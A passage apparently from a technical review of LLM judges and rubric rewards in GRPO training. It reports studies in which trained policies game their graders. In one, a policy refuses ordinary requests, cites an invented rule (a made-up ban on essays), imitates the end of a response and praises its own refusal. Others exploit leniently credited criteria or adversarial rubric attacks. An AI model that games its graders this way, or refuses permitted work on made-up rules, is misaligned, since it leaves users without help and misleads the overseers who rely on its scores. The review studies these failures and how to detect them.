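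All eight verdicts are the same on the second call, but only one of the eight ratings is. A developer who counted exact matches would therefore choose the true-or-false format, even though it ties 16 of the 28 pairs, compared with two for the first set of ratings, and reinforces F as strongly as A. The other seven ratings change by about a point, but the two sets still correlate at 0.92.

If the policy improves and stops producing responses like G and H, every verdict is "true". The judge is still perfectly repeatable, but the policy learns nothing from the group. The ratings of the remaining six responses still contain some information, but they correlate at only 0.55. GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the noise along with the signal.

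A coarse scale gives repeatable verdicts only if few responses lie near its cutoff. With a pass mark of 7 in this example, the verdicts on E and F would change on the second call.

Real rubrics produce fewer ties because they combine several criteria. With ten equally weighted criteria, a reward can take 11 values if the verdicts are true or false and 101 if they are ratings. In the reference format, 26% to 38% of pairs tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniform-group rate in seven.

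### How fine the scale should be

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) gives a statistical reason to use more than two grades. If a verdict comes from comparing a hidden score with a cutoff, every score can move closer to or further from the cutoff without changing any verdict. A third grade adds a second cutoff, which makes such changes detectable under the paper's model. Cole recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for criteria that a response doesn't meet, partly meets or fully meets. The model approximately fitted the mathematics and science data but did not fit the HealthBench data, and the experiments didn't involve training.

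Finer scales also gave better results in a training experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which used DPO to reduce a model's toxicity. DPO trains on preferences between responses instead of group rewards. The effect sizes were 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with binary ratings.

Giving a judge more score options doesn't always make it less biased. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that five of the six judges had the weakest bias towards certain positions in the list of scores when there were three or five options. The bias was usually strongest with two or nine.

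Agreement between judges isn't a good basis for choosing a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six language models and twelve people scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. As a panel, the models agreed with each other most on the 0–10 scale (ICC 0.950, against 0.944 on 0–5), but they agreed with people least on that scale (0.805, against 0.853 on 0–5). Raters could give fractional scores, so the study tests the range of the scale more than the number of grades.

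A developer can also break ties without extra calls by using expected ratings, as the best version of RaRE does. If the judge gives probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the expected rating is 3.9. If the probabilities are 10%, 70% and 20%, it is 4.1. The most likely rating is 4 in both cases.

The finer reward can't fully explain why that version did best. When Liu and colleagues kept the expected ratings but calculated the confidence weights differently, the score on a subset of 1,000 prompts fell from 33.6% to 21.4%, below the untrained model's 26.6%. A continuous reward also doesn't guarantee a useful spread. Xie and colleagues' 8B probe produced nearly identical rewards.

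### Critique first or verdict first

If the critique comes first, a mistake in it can lead to a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why putting the verdict first helped the smaller judge more. Policies trained with that judge gained 1.8 points on average, while those trained with gpt-oss-20b gained almost nothing. In the reference format, replacing the smaller judge with gpt-oss-20b added only 1.1 points.

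The verdict-first format had the highest policy score of the three critique formats in 12 of 16 comparisons, including two ties. It also had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the highest decision-rule robustness in seven.

Its lead over verdicts without critiques must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance. Misleading critiques can't explain it, because in both formats the judge returns its verdict before writing any critique, and the policy receives only the verdict. Verdicts without critiques were the most repeatable of the three formats, yet they trained the best policy in only three of 16 comparisons, including one tie.

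Tie rates don't predict the results any better. The table shows the percentage of tied pairs, with the percentage of uniform groups in brackets, over the first 80 steps of one run per setting.

| Policy, judge and subject | Reference | Verdict only | Verdict first | All criteria together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | 36.3 (7.3) | 40.4 (9.5) | 43.7 (12.6) | 39.4 (8.3) |
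| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | 32.5 (4.7) | 35.8 (7.7) | 33.9 (5.6) | 57.0 (25.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, gpt-oss-20b, medicine | 30.8 (4.4) | 30.4 (4.4) | 29.8 (4.2) | 31.8 (5.2) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, gpt-oss-20b, science | 32.8 (6.4) | 30.0 (5.0) | 27.8 (3.6) | 32.7 (6.6) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | 38.0 (8.4) | 44.5 (12.6) | 45.5 (14.2) | 41.4 (10.4) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | 26.3 (2.6) | 38.5 (10.3) | 33.6 (5.9) | 63.6 (33.8) |
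| Qwen3-1.7B, gpt-oss-20b, medicine | 34.8 (6.2) | 69.4 (38.8) | 36.2 (8.4) | 35.9 (6.9) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, gpt-oss-20b, science | 28.9 (4.3) | 35.2 (12.0) | 30.6 (4.7) | 35.9 (7.6) |

With the smaller judge, putting the verdict first produced more ties than the reference format in all four settings, but the resulting policies scored higher on all eight tests. The most extreme case is Qwen3-1.7B trained on medicine with gpt-oss-20b, where leaving out the critique doubled the tie rate to 69.4% and made 38.8% of groups uniform. The policies still scored 26.2 on HealthBench and 32.3 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 26.1 and 32.1 with the reference format.

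This may be a quirk of the single run used to measure the tie rate, since the scores are averaged over several runs. Ties also do less harm if the tied responses are equally good, or if the distinctions a format loses were mostly noise. Across all 24 changes in the table, the change in tie rate has a correlation of only about −0.25 with the change in the policies' average score.

### Grading all the criteria in one call

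Batching reduces the number of calls. RuscaRL, for example, would need 512 per training step instead of 5,888. But batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, repeated-call agreement in seven, and decision-rule robustness in six.

The smaller judge degraded the most. It returned "true" more often at every position in the rubric, especially at early and middle ones. On science prompts, its tie rate rose to about 60%, and the policies lost 1.7 points on average. With gpt-oss-20b, the average loss over both subjects was 0.4 points.

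When a judge gives several verdicts in one answer, each can influence the next. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models this as a serial effect, along with a cold-start effect and a shift across the whole batch. In *Judged in Company* (2026), putting the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25 changed 11% to 22% of decisions on two tasks for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Both the judge's earlier verdicts and the text of neighbouring items contributed. These batches contained separate items, such as social media comments, rather than criteria for a single response.

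A shift that affects a whole call is a particular problem for GRPO. Each response is graded in its own call, so an unusually lenient call raises only that response's reward, and subtracting the group mean doesn't remove the error. Suppose a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria, and the error on each verdict has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the reward's error is about 0.09. If errors in the same call have a correlation of 0.3, that figure doubles to 0.18. Repeated-call agreement is measured separately for each criterion, so it could be identical in both cases. A developer who batches criteria should also measure how much the total reward changes between calls.

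The order of the criteria also affects the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* had six judges score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, changing the order each time. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the data, and reached 0.8 in one case. The larger gpt-oss model was about as sensitive to order as the smaller one.

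If the judge grades every response to a prompt with the criteria in the same order, any effect of that order that shifts all the scores equally disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Shuffling the criteria separately for each response would turn that shift into noise. A developer who wants to vary the order should therefore change it between prompts and keep it the same for all responses to one prompt.

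Stronger judges may lose less from batching. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine human-labelled datasets, grading criteria both together and separately. Their main conclusion, about whether cheaper classifiers could replace these judges, was the same in both modes. They also note that grading criteria separately raises the cost far less than it raises the number of requests. *Judged in Company* recommends grading ambiguous items one at a time and storing the shared start of the prompt so that the judge doesn't reprocess it on every call.

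## Reliable graders that still give a bad reward

Training rewards the policy for scoring highly with the grader, so the policy drifts towards responses that the grader overrates. The responses in an audit set were not optimized for the grader's score, so some kinds of overrated response may be too rare there to affect any reliability coefficient.

### How training finds rare errors

Suppose a grader scores 999 of every 1,000 responses correctly but gives the highest possible score to the remaining one, which is worthless. An audit of 400 responses would include no such response 67% of the time, and including one would barely change the results. But when the grader is used to pick the best of several responses, it picks a worthless one 0.8% of the time from eight responses and 63% of the time from 1,000.

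GRPO repeats a milder version of this selection at every step. RuscaRL's policy writes 512 responses per step, so a type of response with a probability of one in 1,000 would appear about once every two steps. If the grader overrates it, the update makes it more likely in later steps.

A policy can take many steps to exploit a grader's bias. Wang and colleagues' policies exploited six of eight planted biases, and Gupta and Joshi report that this took between 68 and 478 steps. A 50-step trial run would have ended before the policies exploited any of them. Comparing graders by the policies they train can therefore miss a weakness if the runs are too short.

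### Similar audit scores, different policies

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, whose scores count as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores on about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges learned to write out their reasoning before scoring, first by imitating the gold standard's reasoning and then by training with a reward for accurate scores.

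The audit set had 738 examples from the same source as the judges' training data. Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three small policies for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold standard scored the trained policies on 1,000 reserved prompts.

| Judge | Alpha with the gold standard | Policies, according to the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
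| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | Very high scores |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | Very high scores |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 0.860 | Better than with short reasoning |
| 8B, short reasoning | 0.799 | Severe reward hacking |

Reward hacking here means the training judge's scores kept rising while the gold standard's scores fell. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges delayed the decline in the gold standard's scores, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it.

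Three judges had an alpha of about 0.86, but the policies trained against them turned out very differently. No cutoff separates the good judges from the bad ones, because the 14B judge without reasoning scored higher than the 4B judge with reasoning. Krippendorff's minimum of 0.80 would reject only the judge with short reasoning, which fell 0.001 short. These alphas measure agreement with the reference labels, which is a more demanding test than a repeat audit, yet they still couldn't predict how the policies would turn out.

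The "very high scores" were misleading too. With the 4B reasoning judge, the gold standard's scores for the Llama-3.1-8B policy rose slowly for at least 700 steps and then jumped. Liu and colleagues read 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the request, cited an invented rule against it, added text that imitated the end of the response, and then praised its own refusal. For example, when a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused and cited a made-up ban on writing essays.

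The policy had therefore learned to get undeserved high scores from the gold standard as well as from its own judge. The small judges probably picked up this weakness by imitating the gold standard's reasoning, since policies trained with judges that skipped this imitation step didn't get high scores from the gold standard. Adding warnings to the gold standard's instructions did not help.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. When GPT-4.1 compared answers on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, the policy beat the baseline model 89.6% of the time, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. The policy won only 39.1% of the time on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the other two policies did less well on Arena-Hard. But a policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge used a similar trick to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on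 hard prompts. That judge had agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of its audit comparisons.

### When training multiplies ordinary errors

A policy can exploit a grader without using an unusual strategy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two rubric graders and checked the graders' verdicts against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, they audited the graders on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts.

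During training, they looked at newly credited criteria, meaning those the grader marked as met at one checkpoint but not 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Grader and subject | Audit: agreement with the panel | Audit: wrongly credited, share of all verdicts | Training: wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
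| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Part of the jump from 10.3% to 39% comes from the choice of denominator. Suppose the panel accepts 30% of the criteria in the medical audit. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejects 6.8% of all criteria, so it correctly credits 23.2%. It also wrongly credits 10.3%, so 31% of its credits are wrong. The figure for gpt-oss-120b is 15%. A developer should report this share, because the policy's reward comes from credits.

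Training caused the later rise to 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. In 36.0% of them, the response met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the response left unstated, and in the other 29.4%, it accepted a related but different point. These proportions hardly changed during training or between graders, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. The audit responses would therefore have shown a developer how the policy would exploit the grader, but not how often.

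The damage was visible on HealthBench, where the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each configuration had only one training run, but two larger policies trained with GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts showed the same growth in wrong credits.

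The audit also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrongly credited 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected only 1.0%. This supports the suspicion that a version of the same model graded poorly in RuscaRL because it was too lenient, although Mahmoud and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B grade all the criteria in one call.

A more accurate grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, while conciseness had fallen by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded a response for containing something, and few penalised errors or padding.

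### Agreement and exploitability

Developers can test a rubric for weaknesses before training by attacking it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 responses per criterion, each meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 0 to 10. A separate model that couldn't see the scores then checked whether the responses scoring 7 or more violated the criterion. The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that scored 7 or more and were confirmed as violations.

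The table compares rubrics from six sources, plus two edited versions of PReMISE's rubric, on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses. Alpha measures agreement among three judges. The next column shows the share of pairs on which at least one of five repeated verdicts differed from the majority.

| Rubric | Alpha | Pairs with inconsistent repeats | Verified fool rate |
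|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.811 | 9.6% | 29.5% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.805 | 8.5% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.762 | 11.9% | 53.1% |
| CritiQ | 0.752 | 4.4% | 54.0% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.719 | 10.9% | 54.0% |
| PReMISE, edited with a limit on lost agreement | 0.709 | 11.8% | 38.1% |
| PReMISE, edited without a limit | 0.672 | 16.1% | 32.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.614 | 6.4% | 31.6% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI both pass Krippendorff's minimum of 0.80 and are about equally repeatable, but attacks on Inverse CAI succeeded more than twice as often. The checking model's mistakes can't easily explain this difference. Human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the exploits it flagged, and even if only that share of the Inverse CAI exploits were real, the attack success rate would still be about 50%.

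The edits to PReMISE's rubric added instructions such as limits on when a criterion applies and caps on the score. They made the rubric harder to exploit but lowered agreement between the judges. A developer who chose the version with the highest alpha would pick the easiest of the three to exploit.

A poor rubric can have a low fool rate if its criteria rarely apply, because an attacker then has little chance of a high score. On another dataset, Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to only about 3% of prompts. Roy and colleagues also didn't train any policies. Their attacker could read each criterion, but a policy has to find weaknesses by trial and error, so the fool rate measures how many weaknesses exist, not how soon training would find them.

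### Coefficients that describe the answers instead of the judge

Some reliability coefficients need only one set of scores and no labels, so they are tempting for a quick audit. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of them on 210 short science answers. Zhu assembled each answer from chosen sentences, so he knew which of the ten elements on its checklist it contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 4.72% of the verdicts in its 180 readable outputs were wrong.

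The first coefficient, KR-20, measures whether answers that contain one element tend to contain the others:

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of elements, $p_j$ is the share of answers that contain element $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. With the correct labels, each element appears in about 55% of answers, so the sum is about 2.48. The total scores have a variance of about 4.67, so KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.48/4.67), or 0.52. Haiku's verdicts also gave 0.52, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable than Haiku. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

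The other two coefficients apply when an answer passes by containing a minimum number of elements. The dependability index compares the squared distances of true scores and observed scores from the pass mark. It runs from 0 to 1, so a reader can mistake it for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. Livingston-Lewis accuracy does measure that share, but a decision is correct only if the answer would get the same result on a much larger set of similar elements, so the choice of these ten elements counts as a source of error.

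| Pass mark | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability, judge | Dependability, correct labels | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

Both coefficients fall well below 1 even on the correct labels, which contain no errors. At a pass mark of 4, the judge scores higher than the correct labels on both. Zhu recommends that developers who have labels also calculate any such coefficient on them, to see what a perfect judge would score.

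He also criticises a paper for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability depends on how varied the scored samples are. The paper did vary the judge's instructions, which at least reveals something about the judge.

According to the labels, Haiku credited 10.4% of the elements that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. If those five elements were missing about as often as the others, Haiku credited them in roughly four out of five answers that left them out. The sample is small, but a policy trained with this judge could collect nearly all the points on those lines while leaving those elements out.

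### Why an audit expires, and how to repeat it

An audit becomes less relevant as the responses change, even without exploitation. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to tell correct from incorrect answers to math problems. The answers came either from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, or from mostly newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. They combined three judge models with three training methods, and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right with the answers presented in both orders.

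In all nine combinations, judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the newer answers helped every time, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on the newer answers usually did better on them than on the older ones, so the drop wasn't simply due to the newer answers being harder to judge.

These shifts came from models that had not been trained against the judge. Training against the judge moves a policy towards responses that exploit the judge's weaknesses, so its responses could diverge from the audit set faster. However, these judges were trained on particular models' answers, and a judge that is only prompted may be less sensitive to the change.

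*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to repeat the audit during training:

1. Keep a fixed set of prompts that differ from the training prompts.
2. Every 20 steps, have the current policy answer them.
3. Score each response with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family.
4. Track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger judge rejects.

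A growing gap between the two judges' scores is the warning sign, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. A developer can also score the new responses twice with the training judge to check whether its within-prompt reliability is falling as the responses become more alike.

The policy that invented rules to justify its refusals could pass this check, because the stronger judge also gave its responses high scores. Reading a few dozen of those responses would have revealed the invented rules. Another option is an automated auditor that doesn't use the judge's scores. Gupta and Joshi report that one such auditor flagged all six runs in which policies exploited planted biases.

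Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink while the policy is learning to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward did not show this peak, because it was highest at or near the final checkpoint.

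### A second judge and too few prompts

A check with a second judge needs enough prompts to give a clear answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the model before and after training, the gain was 0.023.

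The data can't establish that two fifths of the improvement was specific to the training judge, although it looks that way. The published effect sizes imply a 95% interval for the second gain from about −0.02 to +0.06, which includes zero and the original 0.039. Rao and Callison-Burch call the check inconclusive. They had also picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the first gain. New responses would remove some of that exaggeration even if the judge stayed the same.

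The check would be more informative if both judges graded the same responses, because any difference between the gains would then have to come from the judges. Using more prompts would also help. With scores as variable as these, a developer would need about 460 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.023.

### The case for auditing reliability anyway

Reliability audits are still worth running despite these failures, partly because they are cheap. In the Autorubric experiment, using the judge to score 12,800 responses over 50 training steps cost about $12. At that rate, an audit that scored eight responses to each of 50 prompts three times would cost about a dollar.

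The audits also detect when a grader's scores are too unreliable for the other checks to matter. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. In Yagubyan's data, the scores for two similar answers had a within-prompt reliability of about 0.15, which limits their correlation with the answers' real quality to about 0.39, however well the rubric describes what the developer wants. A developer can use the audits to check whether most groups have reliability this low before paying for a training run.

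In the experiments above, large differences in agreement did help distinguish better rewards from worse ones. In Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini scored 9 points below gpt-oss-120b in medicine and 16 below in science, and the policies trained with it exploited it far more. In Liu and colleagues' study, training on the gold standard's labels raised the 14B judge's alpha from 0.417 to 0.878. An original Qwen3 model, used as a reasoning judge without this training, barely improved the policies.

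Defenders can also point out that reliability audits were not designed to replace validity checks. PReMISE, for example, separately measures agreement, fit with human preferences and resistance to attack. This defence works only if developers also run the other checks.
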